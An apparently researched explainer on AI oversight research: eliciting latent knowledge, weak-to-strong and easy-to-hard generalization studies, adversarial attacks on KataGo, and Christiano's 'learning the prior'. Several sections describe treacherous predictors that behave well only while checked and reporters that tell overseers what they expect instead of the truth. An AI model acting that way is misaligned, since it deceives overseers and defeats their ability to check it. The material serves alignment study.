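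Consistency checks might also separate the policies. For example, if two models can't communicate, the truth might be the easiest answer for them to agree on. Christiano doubts that this scheme would work, since a model good enough to predict the checks could give answers that pass them, but he doesn't rule out others, such as comparing a model's answers at different points in training.

None of these replies shows that training will select the instrumental policy. Christiano concludes that developers may have little control over which policy they get, and he says there is a reasonable chance that someone will find a way through one of the gaps in the argument.

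### Search and design

All the checks so far judge a model by its answers. Christiano notes that even a crude understanding of how a model arrives at them might be enough to distinguish honest reporting from the instrumental policy. Flint reads the argument as a general case against building AI by search, in which developers try out many policies and keep whichever scores best. Flint writes that it would be odd to find a chopstick factory where one part made sticks of various shapes and another only graded them. Engineers design aeroplanes and microwaves from principles they understand, and Flint wants AI developers to work more in this way.

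Christiano replied in the comments that search currently beats design by a wide margin in AI. Future AI systems might close the gap by doing the designing, but until then he prefers to prepare for a world that relies on search.

Another commenter argued that even if engineers understood every part of a system they had designed, it would pick up ideas that nobody had put there once they told it to read a book. Flint agreed that a designed system would most likely still search for explanations and plans when in use. The commenter, who worked on architectures with a hand-written learning algorithm, reported the same problem of inaccessible information there. Design could therefore make the learning process easier to understand while leaving much of what the system learns inaccessible.

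### Knowledge that decomposition never produces

Iterated amplification makes the overseer faster, larger and more experienced. The overseer may still miss some of what a model knows, because amplification relies on splitting questions into parts, and some knowledge can't be broken down this way. For example, a programmer may sense that a piece of code will be hard to maintain, but have no argument for this except that their similar hunches have usually been right.

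Suppose a network trained on past votes predicts how senators will vote, partly by using signs of a private agreement between two of them. An overseer who wants to know whether there is an agreement asks its helpers how the two have voted, whom they have met and what they have said in public. If no answer points to an agreement, the label is "no agreement", and the distilled model learns to give that answer. The overseer can use the network to forecast the next vote, since anyone can check the forecast against the result. But to ask the network about the agreement, the overseer would need a version that reports such things truthfully, and it still has no way to get one.

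Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) argue in *Eliciting latent knowledge* that an overseer could understand less than the model it oversees, even if amplification works as well as anyone could hope. For example, a future version of AlphaFold, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins, might take far less computation to train than a model that can explain step by step why a protein folds as it does. An overseer with the same computing budget as the predictor would then understand less than the predictor.

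An opposing hope is that human reasoning transfers well enough that a person who could think for a very long time would work out most of what a model knows. Christiano's argument doesn't rule this out, but amplification would have to reach that knowledge about as efficiently as competing methods.

### How a prior can contain a better one

A second argument of Christiano's, also from 2020, concerns the learning method's implicit prior. It starts from universal priors, which are broad enough to give some weight to every computable way of predicting. If P is universal, then for any computable prior Q there is a constant c above zero such that, for all data x:

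P(x) > c · Q(x), and so −log₂ P(x) < −log₂ Q(x) + log₂(1/c)

The quantity −log₂ P(x) is the total penalty, in bits, for predicting the data with P. This penalty exceeds Q's by less than log₂(1/c) bits, however much data there is. If c is 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, the limit is 1,000 bits. That averages a thousandth of a bit per prediction over a million predictions, but it could average two bits per prediction over 500. A universal prior may therefore predict poorly when data are limited, and a prior contained within it may do better.

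Christiano gives the example of a programming language in which programmers must type every character ten times. A program that would normally take 300 characters takes 3,000. But a programmer could first write an interpreter for an ordinary language. If the interpreter would normally take 50 characters, it takes 500 here, and the programmer can then write the 300-character program normally, for a total of 800. A prior that favours short programs will therefore favour using the interpreter.

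Christiano argues that an agent can play the part of the interpreter. Most random programs describe worlds in which nobody exists to make predictions. An agent that reflects on its own existence can rule these out before seeing any data, so it has a better prior than a random draw of programs. The indirect route wins if:

bits to specify the agent + bits to predict the data with the agent's prior < bits to predict the data directly

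The shortest good predictor may be a program containing an agent that is trying to predict well. Christiano thinks the simplest solution for a neural network trained to answer informal questions might similarly be an agent that reasons about how people use language.

One way this could do harm is that the learned prior generalizes badly to questions people care about but can't check. Everyone's AI systems would have this flaw, but it would hurt people who want to know whether things are really going well more than a system that pursues an easily measured goal. Such a system may never need answers to those questions. Christiano compares these people's position to that of a company run entirely on tests of easily measured results, which would let its code decay and lose its customers' goodwill.

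The other is treachery. Agents with very different goals would all have reason to predict well while someone was checking, and an agent with a goal other than accurate prediction might pursue it once the checks stopped.

Christiano says it is unclear how serious either harm is in practice. The argument is theoretical, and its weakest step is the one from universal priors to neural networks, because it depends on an agent being the simplest solution training can find.

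Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, argue that treacherous predictors would be rare. They propose a "Scientist AI", which estimates the probability that statements are true and never trains on the consequences of its own predictions. To cause the kind of disaster they consider, it would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way over many questions. They prove, under stated assumptions, that:

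P(training produces a dangerous predictor) ≤ C · R

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors at any level of training loss, before training favours some predictors over others. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply this share. If R were one in a million and C were 100, the probability would be at most one in 10,000. They argue that both numbers should be small but don't measure either. Christiano's argument is directly relevant to R, because if agents are a short route to good predictions, they may not be rare among predictors with a low loss.

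Christiano's own response is to give the learning system a prior so good that no agent inside it could improve on it. He proposes a way to do this in "Learning the prior".

### Eliciting latent knowledge

Christiano, Cotra and Xu restated the difficulty in December 2021 as the problem of eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), which is how to train a model to report what it knows when people can't check the answer. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which published their report, describes ELK's core difficulty as learning how to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's.

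In their example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault. One part of it, the predictor, forecasts what the vault's camera will show after a given series of actions. A plan can lead to a picture of a safe diamond either because the diamond is safe or because someone has replaced it with a fake. The developers add a second part, the reporter, which reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" They train the reporter on cases simple enough for people to judge correctly.

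At least two reporters would pass this training. The direct translator reports on whatever in the predictor represents the diamond. The human simulator reports what a person would believe after seeing the video and the actions. Their answers differ when someone has swapped the diamond without leaving visible signs.

In the earlier example of the deep station, the direct translator would answer 11 minutes if it had computed the effect of the smoke, and the human simulator would give the overseer's answer of 6 minutes. The human simulator is a simpler danger than the instrumental policy because it only has to predict a person and needs no information about training or scoring.

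The new framing also made it easier to say when a model knows something. Christiano, Cotra and Xu offer no general definition of knowledge but look for clear cases. If the predictor gets the camera image right because it represents the swap, and the reporter still answers that the diamond is there, the model has answered wrongly despite knowing better.

They then tried to find a training method that would always produce the direct translator. One person would propose a method, and another would look for any conceivable case in which it failed. Several proposals added a penalty or reward to the training objective to make it favour the direct translator, even though both reporters fit the labels. The last proposal in the table comes from ARC's *ELK prize results*.

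| Proposal | Why it might favour the direct translator | Counterexample |
|---|---|---|
| Penalize complexity | It needs only a dictionary between two sets of concepts, not a whole model of a person | For a large enough predictor, the dictionary could be longer than the model of a person |
| Penalize computation | It can look up what the predictor has already worked out | Simulating a person may take a fixed amount of work, while translation grows with the predictor |
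| Penalize use of the predictor's later steps | It can read off a theft before the predictor has worked out the video | The predictor may establish that a robber will leave no trace before it establishes whether there will be a theft |
| Penalize inconsistency between situations | It gives similar answers about similar events, whether or not people could detect them | A reporter could learn to pass every consistency check that people can apply |
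| Reward answers that vary more | Its answers respond to events that don't show on camera | A reporter could use the predictor's state as a random seed to choose between stories that fit the video |

This kind of counterexample shows only that a method could fail. Christiano, Cotra and Xu were most hopeful about penalizing computation, because a well-chosen dataset might contain problems on which translation was much faster. Christiano put the chance that ELK can be solved in the worst case at perhaps 50%.

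### Elicitation in 2025 and 2026

No general solution exists as of 2026. Friedl and colleagues proved that even perfect feedback can't guarantee honesty, but their proof doesn't rule out methods that use a model's internal states or favour honest models in some other way. It also assumes that the model and its developers describe the world with the same variables, so it doesn't address the translation between concepts that ARC considered central.

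Some methods use no human labels. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) introduces a method that searches for a set of labels that are logically consistent and that the model can easily predict from one another. On a task where pretrained models far outperform people, training on these labels reached 80% accuracy, as good as training on correct labels, while human annotators scored about 60%. But the method finds only concepts already prominent in the model. For example, it failed when the researchers secretly defined a good poem as one that mentions the sun.

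In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) asked models to pick the correct one of two solutions to a mathematics problem, after adding a note that a character agreed with one of them, chosen at random. Performance fell, and it fell most with prominent distractions like this one. On politicians' statements, most methods picked up political leaning even when prompted for factual accuracy. A person's beliefs can evidently be more prominent in a model than the truth, so a human simulator, which reports those beliefs instead of the truth, could arise without any labels.

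They also tested training sets with very few false or malicious examples, and sets that mixed mathematics with political opinions, where a method should have reported low confidence on the opinions. None of the techniques was reliable on any of the three challenges. Combining several predictors, or adding labels from an easier task, helped only partly.

Other methods read a model's internal states. *Split Personality Training* (2026) reviews work in which simple linear probes recovered correct answers from models that gave wrong ones, and work in which researchers trained separate decoders to describe internal states in words. Its own method trains a second persona inside the model that can access and report on those states. Reading internal states could work around the limits of judging answers alone, but a decoder or persona that learns from people's judgments could also learn to describe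 what people expect rather than the states themselves.

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes telling the model during training how good its oversight is, from poor to good, and then asking it in deployment for the answer an ideal evaluator would approve. The model would still have to extrapolate, because none of its training labels came from oversight that good.

When its data record that someone wrote a claim, the Scientist AI is also trained to estimate whether the claim is true, so developers can ask about the truth separately from what people say. Bengio and colleagues present this as a partial answer to the problem of eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) and acknowledge that the network could still hold beliefs that it can't express in such statements.

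Testing any of these methods requires labels for what a model knows. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a study of a technique that turns internal states into written explanations, took most of its labels from conversation transcripts, which can't establish what happened inside the model. The researchers could test whether a hint in the prompt had caused the model's answer by running the model again without the hint and seeing if the answer changed. They note that this sidesteps ELK only for that construction. There is no comparable test for questions about Alice's thoughts or about a fake diamond that no camera can detect.

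## Experiments on transfer from answerable to harder questions

Developers who train a model only on questions its overseer can answer are relying on that training to transfer to all other questions. Theoretical arguments against this show how transfer could fail, but not how often it does. To measure that, researchers train a model on a supervisor's labels for one set of questions, then score it on harder or different questions whose answers they know but withheld from training.

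### Agreement with the truth and agreement with the overseer

Such a score can measure how often the model gives the true answer or how often it gives the answer its overseer would give. Distillation trains the model to agree with the overseer. The two measures are the same when the overseer is right, so a study of only easy questions can't distinguish them.

They can diverge on the task mentioned earlier from *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, which was to pick the man's post from a pair of blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman. A model trained without human labels reached 80% accuracy, and human annotators reached 60%. The researchers knew the right answers because the bloggers had stated their own gender.

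Suppose the annotators and the model are both right on a share x of the pairs. They are then both wrong on x − 40%, and they agree on:

x + (x − 40%) = 2x − 40%

The model and the annotators can both be right on at most 60% of the pairs, so they agree on at most 80%. If their mistakes were independent, they would both be right on 48% and agree on only 56%. A perfect copy of the annotators would agree with them on every pair but be right on only 60%. A developer who had only the annotators' labels would therefore prefer the copy to the more accurate model. Checking the labels for contradictions would not have helped, because they were perfectly consistent.

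### Training on easier questions

Peter Hase and colleagues (2024) trained models on easy questions with correct answers and tested them on hard questions from the same field. The models often did about as well as models trained on the hard questions. Zhiqing Sun and colleagues (2024) found that models fine-tuned on easy problems did not necessarily solve harder ones, but that reward models trained on easy problems could grade answers to harder ones.

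Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, suspected that such results depended on how researchers had defined "hard". Earlier studies had mostly used human measures such as school grade or the number of reasoning steps. Kordi and colleagues instead collected the results of thousands of language models on six public benchmarks and fitted a formula from educational testing:

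P(model j answers question i correctly) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θⱼ − βᵢ))

Here θⱼ is the ability of model j and βᵢ is the difficulty of question i. A model whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly, and one whose ability is two units higher has an 88% chance. Human measures of difficulty matched βᵢ poorly. The number of reasoning steps had a correlation of 0.49 with βᵢ in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, but −0.08 in MATH, a set of competition problems. A test set that people consider hard may therefore contain many questions that are easy for models.

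They then split each benchmark into ten equal groups by difficulty, fine-tuned a model on one group using the benchmark's own answers, and tested it on the other nine. They counted transfer as successful if the model was more accurate than before fine-tuning. In the main experiments, which used the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, training on the easiest questions of MMLU-Pro, a test of academic subjects, helped on slightly harder ones, but performance declined quickly in the harder half. On ARC, a set of school science questions, there was almost no transfer in either direction. On GSM8K, Qwen models showed moderate transfer, but Llama models showed none for most groups. When the training and test questions differed greatly in difficulty, accuracy sometimes fell below its level before fine-tuning.

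The training sets were small (a tenth of GSM8K's test questions is about 132 problems), which may explain why some gains were slight. Their size doesn't explain why the gains shrank with distance, since all ten groups were the same size.

The human measures may still be more relevant to oversight, because questions are left out of the training set when people can't answer them. Some of these questions could be easy for a model, as the blog posts were. Kordi and colleagues' results are relevant to the worse case, in which the questions people can't label are also hard for the model.

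The training method also affects transfer to harder questions. In *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026), Qwen models trained on 802 simpler instances of some tasks and then faced more complex ones, such as plans with five steps instead of three. Every training method except plain supervised fine-tuning improved results on the harder instances, and a form of reinforcement learning improved them most. The 2018 implementation of iterated amplification used plain supervised fine-tuning for distillation.

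The same paper reports much worse results when the test presented a familiar procedure in another representation, with gains close to zero or even negative. A two-stage curriculum produced substantial transfer, but the designers had to know which representations to prepare for. A model that can handle longer versions of its training questions may therefore still fail on a question that is no harder but looks different.

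With on-policy distillation, in which a teacher model scores the student's own attempts token by token, the difficulty of the training problems seems to matter less. In *Every Coin Has Two Sides* (2026), one set of students trained only on grade-school problems from GSM8K, and another only on DeepMath-103K problems rated above 8 on a scale from 1 to 9. Their final average scores differed by less than two points, although the teacher could rarely solve the hardest problems. Both groups generally did worse than students trained on a varied mixture. The gap between them may be small because the students learned general habits of reasoning, which a teacher can pass on even when it fails to reach the right answer. An amplified overseer who supplies only finished answers would not pass on these habits in the same way.

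### Weak supervisors and stronger students

Collin Burns and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI simulated people overseeing a more capable model by having a small model label the training data for a large one. They called the result weak-to-strong generalization. Their measure of success, the performance gap recovered (PGR), is:

PGR = (S − W) / (C − W)

Burns and colleagues found that a strong student model trained on a weak supervisor's labels could outperform that supervisor. They measured the improvement as performance gap recovered (PGR), which is the student's accuracy gain over its supervisor divided by the gain the same strong model achieves when trained on correct labels. If the supervisor is right 60% of the time, the student 70%, and the model trained on correct labels 80%, the PGR is 0.5. PGR is based on accuracy, not agreement with the supervisor, so a student that copied its supervisor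 perfectly would score zero.

In that set-up, the supervisor's training questions and the questions it labelled came from the same distribution. Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025) removed this assumption in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*. They trained a small image classifier, AlexNet, on ordinary photographs with correct labels, then had it label photographs that had one of 19 kinds of corruption. They trained a much larger vision model, the student, on these labels and tested it on more photographs with the same corruption. For 11 of the 19 kinds, the student was less accurate than its supervisor, so the PGR was negative.

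The shift here is between the images the supervisor had learned to judge and the corrupted images it had to label. The student's training and test images had the same corruption, so there was no shift between labelled and deployment questions. The same thing could happen in counterfactual oversight if the random draw picked questions outside the overseer's competence. The sample would match deployment, but the labels could be bad enough to leave the model worse than its overseer.

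As a remedy, Jeon and colleagues use several supervisors, each trained from a different random initialization. The supervisors' accuracy varied much more on unfamiliar data than on familiar data, so it is useful to identify the most accurate ones. The student first learns from examples on which all the supervisors agree. Training then also adjusts how much weight each supervisor's labels get. In most cases the best supervisor ended up with the most weight, although the student's training used no ground-truth labels.

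This improved on the best alternative method by 55% for images, 57% for text and 33% for learning human preferences. In one of the text tests, supervisors trained on Indian medical exam questions labeled American ones. Developers could treat a panel of human overseers in a similar way, but this would not help with mistakes they all share. If every overseer missed the smoke in a deep station, their agreement would make the wrong label look especially trustworthy.

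*EnsemW2S* (Agrawal, Ding and colleagues, 2024) trained weak supervisors only on easy questions with correct answers, and each new supervisor's training focused on the tokens that earlier ones had got wrong. The supervisors then combined their predictions to label hard questions for a stronger student. The student performed up to 3.2% better than with earlier approaches on questions from the familiar distribution and up to 2.4% better on harder ones.

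This resembles a later round of iterated amplification, in which limited helpers jointly label questions beyond those they learned from. But the supervisors in this experiment voted on each token instead of splitting the question into parts. The small gains are therefore weak evidence of how much a good decomposition could add.

### Training without any labels

The method that did well on the blog posts is called internal coherence maximization. It assumes that a pretrained model already has concepts such as mathematical correctness, and that developers only need to find labels that match one of them. For a set D of questions xᵢ with proposed labels yᵢ, it tries to maximize:

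U(D) = α · Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other labelled examples) − I(D)

The sum is large when the model can predict each label from the others. I(D) counts contradictions, and α sets the balance between the sum and I(D). The rules for what counts as a contradiction are simple. One is that two different answers to the same mathematics problem can't both be right. Without these rules, the method could get a high score by giving every example the same label.

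The search starts with a few randomly labeled examples, typically eight. It repeatedly picks an example, gives it the label to which the model assigns the highest probability given the other labeled examples, and repairs any contradictions. It keeps changes that raise the score and sometimes keeps one that lowers it, to avoid getting stuck. Finally, the model trains on the resulting labels.

The researchers tested the method with Llama 3 models on recognising correct solutions in GSM8K and true answers in TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. On GSM8K, the method matched training on correct labels. On TruthfulQA, it did so with the 70-billion-parameter model but fell moderately short with the 8-billion-parameter model. The results looked so good that the researchers suspected the correct labels had leaked by accident. They ran the method again on a copy of the data without labels,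 and a coauthor reproduced the findings with separate code.

The same paper reports two other successes, both measured against human or model judgments. On Alpaca, where the model judges which of two responses is more helpful and harmless, the method beat training on crowd workers' labels, but the "correct" answer was the majority view of four people. The researchers also used a variant of the method to label 5,000 pairs of responses, trained a reward model on them, and used it to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, the assistant scored about as well as one trained with Anthropic's production-grade human labels, though it was better at chat and safety and worse at mathematics and coding. Another of Anthropic's reward models gave these scores, so they show agreement with a trusted overseer, not necessarily with the truth.

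Canavan and colleagues later measured how strongly distractions affect unsupervised methods and methods trained on easier questions. They didn't test internal coherence maximization, but they did test a related method that takes less compute and produces labels of similar accuracy. Adding a note that a character agreed with one of two mathematics solutions lowered most methods' accuracy by more than ten percentage points. Most methods stayed within five points of their usual accuracy when one solution instead had extra punctuation, and within two when one was written in an unusual tense.

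They also trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal states, on statements about which of two numbers is larger. They then tested whether it could tell safe sequences of computer commands from malicious ones. They measured the probability that the probe ranked a random safe sequence above a random malicious one, where 0.5 is chance. The probe scored 0.87 on the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 but only 0.67 on the 8-billion-parameter version. None of the unsupervised methods exceeded 0.75 when 99% or more of their training examples were safe.

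The same kind of probe was among the methods that tracked political leaning more closely than truth on politicians' statements. A probe trained on numbers can therefore pick out something useful on a very different task, but its success on one such task poorly predicts its success on another. The methods' confidence was not a reliable warning sign either, since even some that ranked mathematics solutions well were about as confident on political opinions as on those solutions.

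### Go programs and positions rare in their own play

In all these studies, training happened in one or two steps, but KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, alternates search and distillation over a very long training run. As in AlphaZero, its neural network guides a search and is then trained to predict the result of that search and the winner of the game. Nearly all the positions it trains on come from games it plays against itself.

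KataGo is extremely strong in ordinary play. When Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat it 2–1 in July 2026, he had a two-stone head start and played cautiously to protect that lead, according to *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026), a report by the Chinese news site 观察者网.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an adversary against a fixed copy of KataGo, with less than 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. In Go, a player captures a group of stones by occupying every free point next to it. The adversary led KataGo to form a large ring of stones, then surrounded and captured the ring. It won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings but lost to amateurs. Human experts learned the strategy and consistently beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help.

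The adversary won 72% of games even when KataGo searched ten million positions per move. Search uses the network to evaluate the positions it reaches, so when the network evaluates the ring wrongly, the search can make the same error.

KataGo's developer responded by adding ring positions to the training. From December 2022, 0.08% of self-play games started from hand-written examples, and this share later rose to a few tenths of a percent. The retrained program never lost to the original adversary. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then trained new adversaries against it. They also tried two other defences: nine rounds in which an adversary and a defended program took turns training against each other, and a different type of neural network. The table gives search in visits, roughly the number of positions KataGo explores before each move.

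| Version of KataGo or defence | Attack | Visits per move | Games won by the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, before the defence | Original ring | 4,096 | 97% |
| December 2023, retrained | New ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| December 2023, retrained | Gift of two stones | 512 | 91% |
| May 2024, retrained further | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Last adversary of the series | 65,536 | 42% |
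| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Separately trained ring | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Separately trained ring | 4,096 | 4% |
| Transformer network | Retrained original ring | 65,536 | 78% |

Retraining clearly helped KataGo against attacks it had seen. In the nine-round defence, each new version soon beat the adversary it was training against more than 95% of the time. Retraining also made some new attacks harder, and the separately trained ring attack almost stopped working at 4,096 visits. But the defence didn't carry over well from one kind of ring to another, even where people found the differences subtle. The gift attack exploited a weakness unrelated to rings, in which KataGo needlessly let the adversary capture two stones and a rule against repeating positions then stopped KataGo from recapturing.

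The last row of the table reports a test of whether convolutional networks cause the weakness. Most strong Go programs use these networks, which combine information from neighbouring points, so the programs might evaluate a large ring by its local features. Tseng and colleagues instead trained a program with a transformer, which can relate distant points directly, and it had the same weakness. They now suspect self-play is the cause, since training a program only against copies of itself may never lead it to explore such positions.

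Ju, Wu and colleagues, in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, had more success in 2025 with a network that mixes both types of layer. On 24 recorded games by the original adversary, it reduced what they call the attack probability from 70% to 24%. But they didn't train a new adversary against the mixed network, and fixed attacks had been easier to defend against in the past. They also trained their full-board networks on a million human games rather than self-play, though strong human players presumably don't build many such rings either. The purely convolutional network was still highly vulnerable, so self-play may not be the only cause.

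### How far the Go analogy holds

KataGo's search corresponds to the amplified overseer, and training the network to predict the search corresponds to distillation. In both cases, the labels come from a process that uses the model being trained, so a blind spot in the model can affect the labels, as it did with the missing fourth powers. KataGo also shows that a model can become superhuman on the questions its training produces and still fail on others that an amateur would get right.

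The adversary is the least direct part of the comparison, because it searched for positions that KataGo misjudges, while ordinary users don't choose their questions to make a model fail. The win rates measure how badly KataGo does against such an opponent, not how often it fails in normal games. They are more relevant to a distilled model that grades another AI system, because training that system for high grades is also a search for the grader's mistakes.

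Including a human gives an amplified overseer one clear advantage over KataGo's search, since amateurs easily learn to handle the rings. A person who saw the whole board might correct the model, but one who only received answers to questions about separate corners might not notice that the stones formed a ring.

In other respects, Go should be the easier case. The rules determine who won, so each defeat shows the developers that the program made a mistake and provides a correct training label. If an amplified overseer misjudged a station's evacuation time, no result would reveal the error, and the wrong label would stay in the training set. Tseng and colleagues could also generate new attacks automatically and count the losses, but finding attacks took 18 times as much computation as defending against them, which limited the number of rounds. An overseer would need people to judge each new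 failure, and for some questions nobody could.

### Scoring answers to questions nobody can check

These studies could measure success only because the right answers were available, even for questions that were hard for the supervisor. Benchmark authors supplied the answers to mathematics problems, bloggers stated their gender, and the rules of Go determined the winner. Agrawal and colleagues therefore treat transfer from easy to hard questions as a stand-in for transfer to questions beyond human ability, which they can't test because nobody has the correct labels.

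Language models learn from human writing that may contain the test questions or close relatives of them, which could make transfer look better than it would be on questions nobody has answered. Kordi and colleagues could not rule out that their models had seen some of the questions before. Training on easy examples might then mainly prompt a model to use what it has read. On a question that people have never answered correctly, the same training might lead the model to give the usual human answer.

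Researchers can reduce this problem by choosing questions that people usually get wrong but whose correct answers are on record, as with the blog posts. They can also build in the difficulties they expect in real use, as Canavan and colleagues recommend, but they still have to guess what those will be. Suppose developers use an unsupervised method to detect whether AI systems are breaking the law in ways people wouldn't notice. Canavan and colleagues point out that the developers could not test the method on real cases of this kind, so a failure might go unnoticed until it caused a catastrophe.

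## Learning the prior, step by step

When a network trained on easy questions answers hard ones, its inductive bias determines how it generalises. *Learning the prior* (Christiano, 2020) proposed that people do the generalising instead, because a network's implicit prior may favour explanations that any person would reject. People would work out what known data imply for new questions, and networks would only copy their answers. Beth Barnes, who worked on the idea with Christiano at OpenAI, explained a simplified version in *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)* (2021).

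### From reading everything to reading a summary

Let D be a set of questions with known answers, and D* a differently distributed set of questions whose answers we want. In Christiano's example, D contains forecasting questions from the last few years and D* contains questions about the coming years. Or suppose a transport authority has timed evacuations in shallow stations (D) and wants to know how long they would take in deep ones (D*).

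If both sets are small, the authority doesn't need machine learning. It can hire someone to read every record in D, work out the lessons and estimate a time for each deep station.

If D* contains 100,000 questions, the same person can answer a random sample of, say, 2,000, and a model can learn to predict those answers. The model then answers the other 98,000. Because it both trains and works on deep stations, it never has to generalize from shallow stations to deep ones. The person already did that when answering the sample. Christiano adds that this still works with a large D if only a few of its records are relevant to each question.

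The difficulty starts when D contains billions of records and the person has time to read only a few pages. The person then needs the lessons from D in a shorter form, which Christiano calls Z. It might contain a few explicit models for extrapolating trends, some background assumptions, and estimates of many quantities, such as how fast a crowd climbs stairs in smoke. A person can judge how plausible a proposed Z is, or assume it is true and use it to answer a question. Neither task requires looking at more than one record at a time.

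The search is for the Z that maximizes:

log Prior(Z) + Σ log P(y | x, Z), summed over all (x, y) in D

Prior(Z) is the probability that the person gives Z before seeing any of D. P(y | x, Z) is the probability that the person gives the known answer y to question x, assuming Z is true. Z* is the best Z found. The person uses Z* to answer a random sample of D*, and a model learns to predict those answers.

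The known answers in D can come from observation instead of the overseer. The evacuation times were measured with a stopwatch, and the answers to the forecasting questions come from actual outcomes. People provide the overseer's labels when they judge how plausible a candidate Z is and what it implies about the questions in D, and again when they use Z* to label the sample from D*.

In iterated amplification, by contrast, the model is trained to reproduce the overseer's mistakes. Suppose people took seven minutes to leave a smoky shallow station, and an overseer who forgot about smoke would have guessed four. Iterated amplification would train the model to answer four. In learning the prior, a Z that ignores smoke gives the recorded time a low probability, so it scores lower than an equally plausible Z that includes the effect. An overseer who then reads about smoke in Z* might remember it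 when labelling a deep station.

### Three models and four steps

Scoring one candidate Z against a million records would take a million human judgments, and the search may go through thousands of candidates. Barnes's procedure therefore trains models to predict the judgments.

| Model | What people judge to train it | What the model does |
|---|---|---|
| Prior model | How plausible is this Z? | Scores the plausibility of candidates during the search |
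| Likelihood model for D | How plausible is y as an answer to x, assuming Z? | Scores how well each candidate fits the known answers |
| Likelihood model for D* | How plausible is y as an answer to a new question x, assuming Z*? | Answers the rest of D* |

The procedure runs as follows:

1. People judge a range of candidate Zs, and judge answers to questions in D while assuming one Z or another. The developers train the first two models on these judgments.
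2. A search looks for the Z with the highest total score from those two models.
3. As the search moves on, people judge the new candidates, and the developers retrain both models.
4. People receive Z* and use it to label questions from D*. The developers train the third model on these labels.

Few people could assign a log probability to a long text. Barnes suggests asking them which of two Zs, or which of two answers, is more plausible, and fitting the models to their choices. Christiano also expects people to find a ratio, Prior(Z)/Prior(Z′), easier to report. A ratio is enough for the search, which only compares candidates.

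Each model's task is IID if people can judge a random sample of the same inputs that the model will later receive. People can easily do this for the model that answers D*, since they can label as many randomly chosen questions as they have time for. A model trained only on judgments on D would face a distribution shift on D*. When a commenter raised this worry, Christiano replied that developers should either use separate models or train one model on both sets, and never train on D and then run on D*.

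Keeping the other two tasks IID takes continual work because the candidates change during the search, and late ones may look nothing like those people judged at the start. The search also selects for overrated candidates. If the prior model mistakenly gives an absurd Z a high score, the search will tend to find that Z, much as the adversary in Go found positions that KataGo misjudged. Fresh human judgments can correct the score, but the search may then find another mistake. Christiano notes that it helps that the models need to be accurate only for texts close to the current Z.

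### Huskies on snow

In Barnes's example, Z is a guidebook for identifying dog breeds. The labellers know what dogs are but have never learned the breeds. Every husky in D happens to be standing on snow, while some huskies in D* are on grass.

Two guidebooks could identify the huskies in D equally well. One describes a husky as a large, fluffy dog that looks like a wolf. The other says to answer "husky" whenever the bottom half of the picture has many white pixels. A network might well learn the second rule. But people who have never heard of huskies will find the first more plausible, since they expect a breed's name to depend on the dog rather than the ground beneath it.

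Suppose people's judgments give the wolf description a natural-log prior of −5 and the white-pixel rule −20. They then consider the wolf description e¹⁵, or about 3.3 million, times as probable. If both fit the data equally well, the data terms cancel and the wolf description scores 15 higher, however many photographs D contains.

The labellers then use this guidebook to label images from D*. When they see a husky on grass, they recognise a large, fluffy dog that looks like a wolf, so they give "husky" a high probability. The final model trains on labels like this one, so it learns from huskies on grass as well as huskies on snow.

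Now suppose the white-pixel rule fits each photograph better by 0.1. This could happen if several breeds look like wolves, so that labellers give the correct breed a probability of 0.86 with the wolf description and 0.95 with the white-pixel rule. After n photographs, the wolf description leads by:

15 − 0.1n

The two are level at 150 photographs, and the white-pixel rule wins after that. With 10,000 photographs, it would win by 985.

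Enough data will outweigh any fixed preference, as it should, since people's first guesses are sometimes wrong. But a better guidebook might protect against the white-pixel rule. It could describe huskies as wolf-like and add that the photographer took all the husky pictures in this collection on snow. If this guidebook has a log prior of −9 and fits D as well as the white-pixel rule does, it scores higher than that rule at every size of D and overtakes the plain wolf description after 40 photographs. It also works on D*, provided the labellers know that those pictures come from a different collection. The search would still have to find this guidebook, which the objective doesn't guarantee.

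Barnes acknowledges that the example is artificial. In practice, someone would give the labellers an existing guide to dogs or let them study D themselves. The scheme is only needed when the connection between appearance and breed is too complicated for people to infer from a few pictures. It also requires networks that can imitate human judgments well. With weaker networks, the results would depend on both human and machine limitations.

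### Why a plausible explanation is not enough

A model could identify huskies by the snow and still do well under a seemingly simpler scheme that rewards correct predictions and penalizes suspicious-sounding explanations. It could write "pointed ears, wolf-like face" under each picture. Its predictions on D would be right and its explanations would satisfy the graders, but it would still look for snow in a picture with grass.

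In learning the prior, the labellers' predictions depend on the explanation Z, because they know nothing about D except what Z contains. If Z describes pointed ears, they look at the ears. A misleading description would make them label the known pictures wrongly, which would lower Z's score.

One commenter on *Learning the prior* wondered whether knowledge about D could end up in the network that predicts the labellers' answers. A network that had learned to recognise huskies could make a useless guidebook look good. Christiano replied that this network is trained only to match what a person would answer given x and Z, not the correct answer. If a person with a useless guidebook would guess, a network that recognised the husky would predict that person's answers badly, and its loss would go up. Whatever the system learns from D therefore has to go into Z.

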